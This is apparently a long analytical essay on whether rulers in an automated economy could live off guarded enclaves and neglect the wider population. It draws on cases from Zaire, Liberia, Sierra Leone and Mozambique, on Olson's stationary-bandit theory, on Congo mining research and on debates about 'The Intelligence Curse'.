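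Mobutu's most valuable territory was the copper belt in the south. Exiles invaded it from Angola in 1977 and again in 1978, and his army couldn't stop them. Moroccan troops rescued him in 1977, and French and Belgian paratroopers did so in 1978. Western governments backed him because he was a Cold War ally, and he could treat their backing as a substitute for an effective army.

Meanwhile Mobutu kept the east of the country divided. Several rebellions had started there in the 1960s. Reno describes how he stirred up disputes over who owned land and who counted as a citizen. He would back one local strongman, then switch to another. He did more of this as pressure for democratic reform grew.

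Conditions in Zaire worsened after the Cold War, when Mobutu's foreign backers lost interest. Official spending on health and education reached zero in 1992, and the government stopped publishing budgets shortly afterwards. Reno sees the end of this spending as a ruler's logical choice, because services would not have won over a suspicious public. But Zaire was also running out of money. Copper output from the state mining company fell by about nine-tenths between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, and soldiers looted the capital in 1991 and 1993 over their pay. Mobutu had neglected the mines as well as the schools, so he failed even by the standards of a ruler who cares only about enclaves.

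Mobutu's fall began in the neglected east. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, more than a million Rwandans fled to camps just inside Zaire, and some of the killers used the camps as bases. In October 1996 Rwanda and Uganda backed a rebellion under Laurent Kabila. Zairean soldiers mostly looted and ran. Mobutu hired a few hundred mercenaries, many of them Serbs, but they lost the city of Kisangani in March 1997. Kabila's forces took the diamond and copper centres in April and the capital, Kinshasa, on 17 May.

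Zaire was a huge country, and it fell in about seven months to an attack that began more than 1,500 kilometres from the capital. Mobutu had prevented challenges from the population fairly well for three decades, but he could not stop neighbouring states from using his hinterland as a way in. Many of the strongmen he had encouraged in the east later led their own armed groups in the wars that followed. Researchers still dispute how many people died in those wars.

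### Charles Taylor's Liberia

Charles Taylor lived off guarded sites both as a rebel and as a president. He ran Liberia's government procurement agency under President Samuel Doe in the 1980s, then fled the country after Doe's government accused him of embezzlement. On Christmas Eve 1989 he invaded from Côte d'Ivoire with a small force. Within a year he held most of the country, but a West African force led by Nigeria kept him out of the capital, Monrovia.

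Taylor gave his territory a capital at Gbarnga and a nominal government. Foreign firms bought its timber, rubber, iron ore and diamonds. Reno found little or no sign that Taylor's movement built a working administration there or tried to win people over with a programme. By the mid-1990s, about a third of Liberia's population were refugees, and half the people in rebel areas had fled. One of Taylor's commanders, a former US Marine who had built a popular following across ethnic groups early in the war, died in a mysterious shooting. Taylor was rumoured to have seen him as a threat. The rumour is unproven, but it fits the pattern of a leader who worries about able subordinates.

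In July 1997 Taylor won a presidential election with about three-quarters of the vote. Many voters seem to have feared he would go back to war if he lost. The presidency gave him legal powers he hadn't had as a warlord, including control over income from Liberia's register of foreign-owned merchant ships.

Taylor rebuilt little while in office. The government's entire official budget in 1999 was $65 million, a little over $20 per person. According to Reno, Taylor still found money for at least six security units, including an Anti-Terrorist Unit and a "Demon Force", along with irregular personal forces such as "Charlie's Angels". This spending makes it harder to blame the lack of services on poverty alone. It seems to fit better with Reno's account of a ruler who wants several armed groups so that no single one can overthrow him.

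Charles Taylor's income depended on foreigners who could stop buying. The UN banned Liberian diamonds in 2001 because Taylor was arming rebels in Sierra Leone in exchange for diamonds mined there, and it extended the sanctions to timber in 2003. By then, Liberian rebels backed by Guinea had reached the edge of Monrovia. Taylor left for Nigeria in August 2003, six years after his election.

### Executive Outcomes in Sierra Leone

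Sierra Leone's rulers had also weakened their own army. President Siaka Stevens, who had survived two coups, let politicians run diamond mines with their own armed gangs, and by the early 1980s these gangs outnumbered the army by four to one, according to Reno. When the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) rebelled in 1991, the army performed badly, and some soldiers looted alongside the rebels. By early 1995 the rebels had shut down the main mines and come within about 30 kilometres of the capital, Freetown.

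The military government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company staffed largely by veterans of apartheid-era special forces. The company had recaptured the Angolan oil town of Soyo in 1993 with fewer than 100 of its own men, though UNITA took the town back soon after they left.

Executive Outcomes had between 150 and 300 men in Sierra Leone, with a few helicopters. The cost is usually put at about $35 million over 21 months, or roughly $1.7 million a month. The government struggled to pay, and a company with close links to Executive Outcomes obtained a diamond concession. Within weeks of arriving, the force had pushed the rebels back from Freetown. It retook the Kono diamond district in mid-1995 and later helped to recover the titanium mines in the south-west and attack the rebels' main base in the interior.

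This is probably the strongest historical evidence that a small, well-equipped force can hold the sites that matter. But Executive Outcomes still relied on local people, since it worked with the national army and trained the Kamajors, a militia of local hunters who knew the forest. Its opponents were also poorly organised. And the government used it to recover territory, which let the country hold elections in 1996, whereas a neglectful ruler would have stopped at the mines.

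Executive Outcomes didn't intervene when Captain Valentine Strasser, the head of state who had hired it, was deposed by his deputy in January 1996, either. Its contract was to fight rebels, and it had no particular reason to choose between two officers who might both pay it.

A peace agreement with the RUF in November 1996 required Executive Outcomes to leave, and it did so in January 1997. Four months later soldiers overthrew the elected president and invited the RUF to join them in Freetown. The company might not have stopped this coup, since it had ignored the previous one. But the government had paid for a temporary military advantage without fixing the army, which remained after the contractors left.

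### The gas site in Cabo Delgado

A current case is Cabo Delgado province in northern Mozambique, which has huge gas reserves offshore. Since 2017 it has also had an insurgency with ties to Islamic State. The French company TotalEnergies is building a plant on the province's Afungi peninsula to liquefy gas for export. In March 2021 insurgents attacked the nearby town of Palma. They didn't capture the plant, but TotalEnergies pulled out its staff and suspended construction.

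Rwandan troops arrived that July and, with Mozambican forces, retook the coast around the site. TotalEnergies announced a full restart in January 2026, when the project was about 40 per cent complete. It aims to export its first gas in 2029, according to The Rio Times' *1,235 Flee Attacks in Northern Mozambique*. The US Export-Import Bank has confirmed a loan of up to $4.7 billion. By the end of September 2026 the site had 10,000 workers.

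Inland, by contrast, insurgents killed at least 19 people, nearly all civilians, in villages near the town of Mueda between 21 and 31 October. The attackers moved around for more than ten days and clashed with state forces only once, although Mueda has a large garrison and local people knew the fighters were there, according to the conflict monitor ACLED, cited in The Rio Times' *Mozambique Attacks Kill at Least 19 People*. Two more attacks in late November made nearly 6,000 people flee, according to allAfrica's *Attacks by Gunmen in Northern Mozambique Displace Thousands* (2026). RTP's *Moçambique. Insurgentes expandem-se e ameaçam investimentos no norte* (2026) reported ACLED's warning that month that the insurgents were expanding into two neighbouring provinces, Niassa and Nampula. The conflict had killed 6,632 people by mid-2026, according to The Rio Times' *Mozambique Villagers Flee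 Namuno Attacks*.

The gas plant is well guarded and nobody protects the villages, but this probably isn't a deliberate policy of neglect. The government keeps troops inland, and the commander of the EU's military mission blames an overcentralised command, weak intelligence and a shortage of money and supplies, all signs of incapacity. The choice of where to send the best troops may be more deliberate, since foreign governments have strong reasons to care about the coast. The deputy head of the US military's Africa Command said the United States wanted to keep Islamic State from interfering with the gas projects, according to RTP's *EUA querem garantir que Estado Islâmico não interfere nos projetos de gás*.

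The insurgents make money in the places the state doesn't protect. allAfrica reports that they increasingly live off small-scale mining, ransoms and extortion on the roads. One ransom in October brought them $53,000. That is tiny next to a gas project worth billions, but a few hundred men in the bush need far less to keep going.

Mozambique also has a gas platform far out at sea, led by the Italian company Eni, which has been producing since 2022. The onshore plant was delayed by more than four years after an attack on a town outside its fence. For a ruler who means to live off enclaves, a site's location may matter as much as the number of guards.

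### What they all took from outside

None of these rulers lived off their sites alone. Each relied on foreigners for buyers, equipment, armed help and legal recognition.

| Place | Buyers | Equipment and skills | Foreign armed help | Legal recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | Foreign oil companies | Imported rigs and crews | Cuban troops until 1991 | UN member from 1976; US recognition only in 1993 |
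| Equatorial Guinea | Mainly American oil and gas companies | Imported plant, managers and food | Moroccan presidential guards | Secure |
| Mobutu's Zaire | Western metal buyers | Foreign parts and engineers | Moroccan, French and Belgian troops; later mercenaries | Secure until he fell |
| Taylor's Liberia | Timber, rubber and diamond traders | Imported arms and logging equipment | Libyan training and fighters from Burkina Faso | Only after the 1997 election |
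| Sierra Leone, 1995–97 | Diamond traders | Helicopters and their crews | Executive Outcomes | Yes, until the coup of May 1997 |
| Cabo Delgado, 2026 | Gas importers, from 2029 | A French-led consortium | Rwandan troops | Secure |

Buyers were the least loyal of these supporters. In April 1997, while Mobutu was still president, a foreign mining company signed a contract worth about $1 billion with Kabila's rebels, who had just taken the copper region. A ruler who lives off a site can lose the income as soon as someone else takes it. A rival would find it much harder to take over a tax collector's knowledge of a population quickly.

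Rulers used foreign guards partly because foreigners were less likely to want the presidency, but these guards had interests of their own. Cuban soldiers in Angola protected oil installations run by an American company while Washington was backing the rebels. The Cubans left because of a diplomatic agreement over Namibia and Angola, and Executive Outcomes left Sierra Leone because of a peace deal. Guard forces could also be large. In Iraq in 2004, one private firm commanded about 14,000 guards for oil installations alone, according to Ferguson. Automated guards would reduce the number of people needed, but whoever sold them might be able to switch them off.

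Diplomatic recognition lets a ruler sign contracts that foreign courts will enforce, borrow abroad, sit at the UN and buy weapons openly. Gaps in it don't always matter. American companies pumped Angolan oil for years while their own government refused to recognise Angola's, and Taylor sold timber without any recognition. But the lack of it hurt the soldiers who seized Freetown in May 1997. They held the capital, and their RUF allies were strong in the diamond areas, but no foreign government recognised them. They faced sanctions, and Nigerian troops drove them out of the city in February 1998.

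## When governing a region pays

For most of history, rulers have acted as if governing the hinterland brought them a great deal, whereas the case for neglect assumes it brings them little. The economist Mancur Olson explained this behavior in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) without assuming that any of these rulers cared about their subjects.

### The bandit who settles down

Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he defeated.

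Olson thought this preference made sense. A passing gang takes whatever it can carry, because anything it leaves will go to the next gang. People who expect this don't produce much. A bandit who stays and keeps other thieves out can take part of the harvest every year. His victims keep the rest, so they have a reason to plant, save and build, and he gets more than he could by plunder. He also gains from preventing murders, because murdered people can't pay taxes, and from any road or canal that raises his tax revenue by more than it costs him. Olson called this ruler a stationary bandit and compared him to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle.

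The ruler's share of people's income determines how much he will spend on them. Suppose that tax collections peak at a rate of one-third, because higher rates discourage so much work that revenue falls. An autocrat who charges that rate gets one dollar of every three that people earn. He'll pay for policing and roads until the last dollar he spends raises incomes by three dollars, and then stop. A dam that cost $1 million and raised incomes by $2 million would benefit the country, but he would get back only about $667,000, so he wouldn't build it. In symbols, he chooses a tax rate *t* and spending *G* to maximise

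t × Y − G

where *Y* is people's income, which falls as *t* rises and grows as *G* rises.

*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) develops this idea into a formal comparison with democracy. When high taxes shrink the economy, a majority of voters who work for a living lose earnings as well as tax receipts. McGuire and Olson proved that a self-interested majority therefore takes less in redistribution than an autocrat would, and that a majority with a large enough share of market income takes nothing.

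The autocrat's good behaviour depends on whether he expects to stay in power long enough to collect the taxes. If a mill is worth $100,000 and pays $8,000 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last five years gains more by seizing it than by taxing it. Olson wrote that a ruler with no reason to think about the future becomes a roving bandit again. Reno's estimate of how African rulers' terms ended suggests that many rulers have short horizons.

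Rulers also want things other than money. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that stationary bandits behave much like profit-maximisers, citing Stalin and Mao. Both controlled their countries securely for decades, yet their policies caused famines that killed millions of taxpayers. Olson himself thought autocrats harmed society mainly through their appetite for military power, prestige and more territory. A theory about revenue can therefore help explain when governing is profitable, but it is a much weaker guide to what a particular dictator will do.

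Olson also argued that hunter-gatherer bands had little reason to subjugate their neighbours or keep slaves, because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. Farming changed that, and governments followed. The case for neglect is roughly that automation could again make people not worth ruling.

### Coltan, gold and where armed groups settled

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo provide an unusually direct test of Olson's theory. Since the central government lost control of large parts of the east in the 1990s, militias, foreign-backed rebels and army units seeking their own profit have taxed people there. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) examines what these groups did when the minerals around them became more valuable.

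Some of the groups governed quite thoroughly. In September 2017 a militia called the NDC-R had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages, about 16 taxpayers per member. It took a census in each village, charged a monthly poll tax, issued mining permits, punished theft and tax evasion, and had its own anthem.

No government kept statistics on any of this, so surveyors reconstructed the yearly history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites from 1995 to 2013. They spent a week in each village and interviewed six to eight randomly chosen households. Local people who knew the area's history compiled a separate account, and the surveyors spent a day with them going through the differences between it and the household interviews.

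The test relies on coltan, an ore used in electronics, being bulkier and harder to hide than gold. Carriers take coltan from the mine on foot in bags of up to 75 kilograms, and traders fly it out, so an armed man on the path can see it and tax it. A gold miner finds between a tenth of a gram and ten grams a day and can easily hide it, sometimes by swallowing it. The mines are on average about ten hours' walk from the villages where miners' families live, so armed groups could settle at one without settling at the other.

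Both minerals had a price boom that began far from Congo. In 2000 Sony's announcement of the PlayStation 2 set off a speculative rush for coltan, and the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors sought a safe investment. Sánchez de la Sierra used American prices in his main analysis, partly because fighting in a district could change the local price. He compared each place with its own past and with places that lacked the mineral, and accounted for anything that affected the whole region in a given year.

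When the price of coltan rose, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, set up customs posts on the routes out and provided protection. Doubling the price raised an index of this activity by 0.16 standard deviations, and the effect came mainly from mines near airstrips. Groups responded to a rise in the gold price by settling in the villages, where miners' families spent the money. Doubling the gold price raised the index of village activity by 0.33 standard deviations. At the gold mines, groups charged miners for permission to work because they couldn't tax what the miners found.

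The two minerals also had opposite effects on administration. A higher gold price led groups to tax food markets and set up offices to collect the money. A higher coltan price led them to dismantle tax offices and courts in the villages near coltan mines. Sánchez de la Sierra calls this an administrative resource curse. He suggests that groups had limited resources and used those resources where they brought in the most revenue.

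Villagers didn't always lose from a bandit who stayed. A household welfare index, built from cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village, was 0.24 standard deviations higher where a militia had settled and 0.32 higher where an army unit had. There was no such gain under foreign-backed groups and others with outside loyalties. Groups tend to settle in places that are getting richer, which could produce the same pattern, so a second estimate uses a 2003 peace agreement that made many groups leave. With that method, the estimated benefit from militias was larger, at 0.71, and the effect of the main external group was indistinguishable from zero. Villagers seem to do better under Olson's bandit only if he has some tie to the people he taxes, or at least some concern for them.

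The data come from people's memories, in some cases of events nearly two decades earlier. Sánchez de la Sierra also repeated the main estimates over 116 different spans of years, and about 70 per cent had the expected sign, which is decent but leaves many exceptions. The evidence also covers only armed groups, none of which was a government with a UN seat and an air force.

Even so, the coltan result is probably the best evidence for the incentive behind neglect. Income from a port, a power plant or a data centre is even easier to see than coltan, because it passes through a few gates and meters. A ruler who lives on that income needs a customs post far more than a village tax office. The coltan miners did get protection, but they were digging the ore. If machines did the digging, there would be nobody at the mine to protect except its owner.

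### A rule for one region

Narrowing the earlier comparison of B + D with C to revenue and guarding gives a simpler rule. R is the revenue that a ruler gets from a region's people by governing them, G is the cost of governing them, and W is the extra cost of guarding the enclaves and corridors if the ruler leaves. The ruler governs if

R + W > G

The table gives four invented cases, in millions of dollars a year.

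| Case | R | W | G | Net result if the ruler governs (R − G) | Net result if the ruler leaves (−W) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 | 1 | 7 | +3 | −1 | Governs |
| Automation cuts revenue | 2 | 1 | 7 | −5 | −1 | Leaves |
| AI also makes governing cheap | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Governs |
| Guarding becomes cheap too | 2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Leaves |

In the third case, the ruler governs the region at a loss of half a million dollars a year because fencing it off would cost a million. Governments have often kept remote borderlands for similar reasons. In the fourth case that reason is absent, so the ruler's choice depends entirely on how much force it takes to guard the sites.

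The last two cases are close, though. With R at 2 and W at 0.1, the ruler goes back to governing once G drops below 2.1. Nobody knows any of these numbers to within 20 per cent for an automated economy.

R covers only the money the ruler would lose by leaving the region, so it excludes income from a mine and tolls on a highway that machines guard anyway. W should include the risk of losing everything as well as the guards' upkeep. If leaving a region adds a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of losing enclaves worth $60 million, the expected loss is $600,000 a year. Adding this to the fourth case raises W to 0.7, which is enough to make the ruler govern the region. Mobutu would probably have put W for eastern Zaire close to zero a few years before an invasion through it removed him from power.

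The rule also wrongly treats government as a single package. Suppose that in the fourth case the $2.5 million pays for two things. A tax office with some police costs $1 million and brings in $1.8 million. Schools and clinics cost $1.5 million and bring in the other $200,000. A ruler who thinks only about money would keep the tax office and close the schools and clinics. Officials would then probably collect taxes and provide almost nothing, which is predation rather than neglect. Neglect requires R to be low enough that even the tax office isn't worth keeping.

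Schooling takes perhaps fifteen years to raise tax revenue, so a ruler who expects a coup puts little value on it. Machines that made a ruler safer would let him plan further ahead, which on Olson's argument should make him invest more in his taxpayers. But this would help only if those taxpayers will still earn enough to be worth taxing.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) assume that companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They expect firms to stop hiring junior office workers first, then to replace more senior staff as the systems improve. Competitors would drive out any firm that refused. Manual jobs would last longer because robotics is less advanced.

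The political part of the argument starts from the claim that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the position of whoever is in charge, by voting or by revolt. These two reasons are roughly R and W. Once AI does the work, the money comes from whoever owns the AI, the data centres and the power supply. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the government would have no financial reason to fund the schools. *The Intelligence Curse* compares this to countries that live on oil. As a rough test, Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when rich countries' budgets start to look like those of resource states. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil brings in about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

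They expect it to be worse than the oil version. Oil states have some reason to educate people for whatever comes after the oil runs out, and they still need people in the army and the ministries.

R might not collapse. Drago and Laine cite modelling by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages plummet as AI takes over nearly all tasks. In another of the economists' scenarios, automation advances quickly and then stalls, leaving some tasks that only people can do, and wages fall sharply but later recover. So R depends on whether such tasks remain. Drago and Laine also cite Matthew Barnett's argument that owners of fixed resources such as land may end up with a growing share of income. That would raise the value of the hinterland but not of the people living on it, giving a ruler a motive to clear the region.

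Two critics responded to the series in the comments under *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong. One doubted that AI could do every job and still be safe enough for anyone to control. If that critic is right, no human ruler will make this choice. The other thought that lost economic power was a weaker and slower danger than AI-assisted coups, propaganda and lobbying. The essays' defenders replied that coups and lobbying get easier once people no longer matter economically.

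### Oil states that look after people

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 per person, and each had had a single autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109 over the same years, and most people stayed very poor. Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who expect oil-rich rulers to enrich a small circle unless they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos faced such a threat when he took power in 1970, because rebels backed by South Yemen held much of the southern province of Dhofar.

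Revenue from ordinary people was small in both countries, so R can't explain the difference, but W can. The Gulf states are hard to explain with any theory in which rulers invest only in workers. They spend heavily on citizens, who pay little tax, and much less on the foreign workers who do most of the manual jobs. That makes sense if the spending is meant to keep citizens loyal.

Drago and Laine have three objections to taking comfort from this. The ruler still has an incentive to neglect people, a ruler who gives way to a threat can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. Oman is evidence against the second objection, since the services outlasted the rebellion by decades. The third is much stronger, because if Oman's government built clinics out of fear of revolt, a government that technology had freed from that fear would lose this reason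 to build more.

Norway reached a similar result in a different way. Its sovereign wealth fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. The economist Steinar Holden, quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, points out that Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent, fairly honest bureaucracy when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, also cited there, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

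Norway is a weak test of what happens when R collapses, because about 70 per cent of its government's revenue still comes from elsewhere, but it shows why the rule fits autocrats better than democracies. Voters who control the budget spend it on themselves whether or not they pay much into it. In Olson's terms, a majority that lost its wages would have the same interest as an autocrat in extracting tax from the economy, but the money would go to the majority. Elections can also have the opposite effect, as when Colombian politicians gained votes by leaving paramilitaries in place.

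The resource curse is disputed. One of the LessWrong critics rejected the standard story, saying that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything. The objection is fair. Drago and Laine put the Congo's untapped minerals at $24 trillion, but minerals bring in no revenue until they are mined, and the country has also had decades of war. Measures of oil dependence can also mislead, because a badly run country may have no other industry left and so look dependent on oil even if oil did it no harm.

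The reply under *The Intelligence Curse* relies on history and theory more than statistics. It quotes the sociologist Miguel Centeno on Peru, where income from guano, a fertiliser, let the government abolish a regressive tax in 1855 and put off building a modern tax system. The Peruvians who had paid that tax presumably welcomed its end. The case supports the narrow claim that rulers stop taxing people when easier money arrives, but it doesn't show that the people end up worse off.

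Whether a resource curse exists on average matters more to Drago and Laine's prediction that neglect is the default for autocracies than to the claim that a ruler *could* govern by neglect. Their prediction requires the pattern to be common, while the weaker claim needs only a few examples, such as Equatorial Guinea.

### If machines also make governing cheap

AI could cut G as well as R. Software can assess taxes, process claims, translate, teach and answer medical questions for a small fraction of an official's salary. Armed groups in Congo dropped their village courts when they had better uses for their limited resources. A ruler with almost free administrators could keep the courts without giving up those other uses.

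Drago and Laine partly concede this. They expect AI to give states far more infrastructural power, and they argue from this that rulers will spot nearly every threat. But a state that can watch everyone in a region already has much of what it needs to administer it. Suppose that $1 million of the $2.5 million cost of governing goes on sensors, registers and analysis, and that the ruler would still need all of these to keep the region quiet from a distance. Then leaving the region saves only $1.5 million, which is less than the $2 million of revenue it would give up, so the ruler stays. Neglect is attractive only if the ruler can guard the sites cheaply without knowing much about the people outside, for instance because the defences at the fence are good enough.

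Drago and Laine could reply that much of the cost of government goes on physical goods and work. A village still needs pipes, drugs, electricity and road repairs, and robots that provide these cheaply may arrive later than software that does paperwork. They could add that cheap administration is just as useful for control as for services. Acemoglu (2005), in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*, modelled a self-interested ruler who can invest in public goods, and found that more state power helps only up to a point. A ruler too weak to tax has little reason to invest, but one who is too strong taxes so heavily that economic activity suffers.

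The objection probably defeats the claim that automation leads rulers to abandon regions, but the cheapest government to run might only monitor residents with cameras and tax them.

### If generosity costs almost nothing

A ruler with an extremely productive automated economy could support everyone with a tiny share of its output. Giving each of the imagined country's 40 million people $1,000 a year would cost $40 billion. If the enclaves produced $100 billion a year, that would be 40 per cent of their output, and few autocrats would pay it. If they produced $10 trillion, it would be 0.4 per cent. This objection therefore depends on growth far beyond anything an oil state has had. Angola's oil revenue in the early 2000s came to only a few hundred dollars a year per person.

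The revenue rule leaves out any concern for the population, but this is easy to add. In Sánchez de la Sierra's model, each armed group values both its own revenue and the welfare of the people under it, with weights that vary by group. Let A be the amount the ruler would willingly pay each year for the region's people to be better off. The ruler then governs if R + W + A > G. In the fourth case, A needs to be only a little over $400,000. A ruler with billions would need very little kindness to pay that, or just some desire to be seen as a benefactor.

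Drago and Laine answer that countries compete, so one that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind the others. That is a reason to avoid an expensive basic income, but if the cost really is 0.4 per cent of output, it's hard to see a rival overtaking because of so small a handicap.

Past behaviour is a better answer. President Obiang could have cut child deaths in Equatorial Guinea for a modest part of his oil income and didn't. Democracies also pass up inexpensive ways to help the poor. In 2021 the United States expanded a tax credit for families with children, at a cost of roughly 0.4 per cent of national output, and child poverty fell sharply. Congress let the expansion lapse at the end of the year, and child poverty more than doubled in 2022. Some rulers also have a negative A. Eibl and Hertog note that oil-rich regimes tend not to want the modernising effects of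 welfare spending, which fits Reno's account of rulers who weaken their own ministries.

Someone who depends on a ruler's goodwill for food also depends on the goodwill of every later ruler, and has no labor to withhold if one of them stops paying. Even a ruler who sent every household $1,000 a year could leave the region without a court, a police officer or anyone to fix the water supply.

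## Whether machines could hold the sites

Whether machines can hold the sites without the population's consent depends partly on how much ground they would have to guard and partly on what the people outside can do to a fence, a refinery or a road.

### How many guards it would take

Military planners often use a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 residents. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) compares the forces that governments have used to keep order. In Malaya in 1952, more than 111,000 soldiers, police and special constables covered 5.5 million people. In Northern Ireland, Britain kept about 32,000 for a population of 1.6 million for over 25 years. Both come to about 20 per 1,000. At the same ratio, the imagined country of 40 million people would need 800,000 soldiers and police.

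The figure of 20 troops per 1,000 residents is well known but poorly supported. Quinlivan said that his cases illustrated the idea but didn't prove it, and that having enough troops doesn't guarantee success. The US Army historian McGrath, in *Troop Density*, found that the figure rested on some questionable assumptions. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested it in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), using data on 171 campaigns against insurgents since the First World War. He found no support for it as a threshold, or for the other common rules of thumb. Campaigns with more troops per resident had somewhat better results on average, but force size alone predicted the winner poorly.

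Quinlivan's ratio also estimates the force needed to make a place orderly enough for ordinary civil life. A ruler who has given up on that goal needs to guard the perimeters of the sites, and the force this takes depends more on the length of the perimeters than on the number of people living outside them.

Suppose the ruler puts a circular guard line with a radius of 5 km around each of the twenty sites. That leaves a couple of kilometres of empty ground between the line and a typical site. Each circle is about 31 km around, so the twenty come to about 630 km. The corridors add 1,500 km. If each kilometre takes ten staff, the ruler needs about 21,300 in total.

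| What the ruler guards | Size | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population, at 20 per 1,000 | 40 million people | 800,000 |
| Lines around the twenty sites | 630 km | 6,300 |
| Corridors | 1,500 km | 15,000 |
| Sites and corridors together | 2,130 km | about 21,000 |

These figures are illustrative, and ten staff per kilometre is an assumption. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so ten staff put only two people on duty on each kilometre. Even at 30 staff per kilometre, the total would be 64,000, or 8 per cent of the 800,000. Corridors take 70 per cent of the staff whatever the rate, as long as it is the same everywhere.

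This calculation leaves out cities. Quinlivan doubted that an outside army could avoid needing large numbers of troops by holding a few enclaves first, because the capitals and ports it would need had grown so large. Bogotá alone had about 5 million people in the early 1990s. If 3 million people lived around the imagined country's ports, factory districts and airport, keeping order among them would take another 60,000 staff at the old ratio. A ruler might instead move the port, or wall it off and let the city decay.

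Guarding the lines would be cheap even with people. At $10,000 a year each, 21,000 guards would cost $210 million a year, about 4 per cent of what Angola's government received annually from oil in the early 2000s. So cost probably isn't what has stopped rulers from doing this. The main attraction of machines is that they might be more loyal than people.

### The argument about the mines

A 2026 exchange on the forum LessWrong about almost exactly this question began with *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a post written during wars in Ukraine and Iran. The post suggests that democracy spread partly because armies needed large numbers of ordinary men with guns. If mass-produced smart weapons replace those men, a government's military strength may no longer depend on its popularity.

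The main critic, who posts as Mis-Understandings, replied that occupying a country is now harder than winning the war, because the occupier has to convince people that the government is legitimate. In this view, only dense occupation by riflemen and police has worked, and robots are no better than people at persuading anyone. Without legitimacy, the critic argued, a conqueror could draw hardly any power from a modern economy.

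A defender of the post answered that this last point would change. A ruler who wants resources more than converts needs only robots that can secure the mines, which then provide the material for more robots. Mis-Understandings replied that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace nearly everyone. Otherwise, insurgents could deny the ruler most of the area's resources.

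The two sides were arguing about several things at once:

- **Income.** Mis-Understandings began by saying that a ruler can't earn much without people's cooperation. That isn't true of a mine that machines run, and the later comments rely on security instead.
- **Access.** Could people outside the fence shut the site down? This is a military question, and the answer may be different for a crowd, a missile and a bomb on a pipeline.
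- **Killing.** How many people would the ruler kill to keep the site open? Another commenter noticed that the two sides more or less agreed on the model and differed on this. A defender of the post can accept that a hostile population makes mass killing necessary and conclude that some rulers would do it.

Killing or expelling everyone nearby would be clearing, not neglect, so the relevant cases are those where the ruler uses some force and most residents stay.

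If "truly hostile" means a population that will keep attacking whatever losses it suffers, it is almost true by definition that only removing that population will stop the attacks. Most people who live near a guarded site aren't like that. The protesters in Turkana wanted jobs from the oil companies and didn't try to destroy the camp. But the critic's claim may also be too weak, because a few hundred fighters can close a road without the support of a whole population. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* itself allows that hackers and saboteurs may still be able to disrupt large systems when governments can ignore mass protests.

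Another commenter thought that Mis-Understandings relied too much on the wars of the 2000s. The commenter argued that Russia and Israel mainly want neighbours that can't threaten them, which doesn't require an occupation. A neglectful ruler wants roughly the same from the hinterland. Mis-Understandings answered that bombing can limit an enemy's actions abroad but can't produce political change. A neglectful ruler doesn't need political change, so the answer doesn't settle much here. One weakness of the comparison is that the ruler's mines and the roads connecting them are in the middle of the hinterland, whereas Israel's power plants aren't in Iran.

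### The Gaza barrier

Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005 and then guarded it mostly from outside. In December 2021 it finished an upgraded barrier, probably the most advanced of its kind in the world, which was about 65 km long and cost around $1.1 billion. It had an underground wall to stop tunnels, a fence about six metres high, cameras, radar, and machine guns that soldiers fired by remote control from operations rooms.

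On 7 October 2023 Hamas, which had governed Gaza since 2007, broke through Israel's border barrier in dozens of places within a few hours. The attackers disabled many of the cameras, communications and remote-controlled guns early on, so commanders couldn't tell what was happening. Israel's military later estimated that more than 5,000 people had crossed. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The army needed two to three days to regain control of the towns and bases near the border, and it called up about 300,000 reservists.

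Several hundred soldiers were stationed along the barrier that morning, more per kilometre than the two on duty in the imagined country. The machines let a small force watch a long line, but they couldn't make up for the force's size once thousands of people attacked together. Mis-Understandings made the general point that military strength has many parts and the enemy chooses which one to test. Guards on a 2,130 km line have to be ready everywhere, because attackers need to be strong in only one place.

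Human error contributed to the failure. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year before, but officers judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. Soldiers who watched the cameras had also reported unusual training near the fence. With a reserve force close by and commanders who expected trouble, the same barrier might have held, or at least delayed the attack long enough for the reserve to arrive. Gaza is therefore weaker evidence against machines than it first appears, but a ruler who relied on machines would probably become complacent in the same way.

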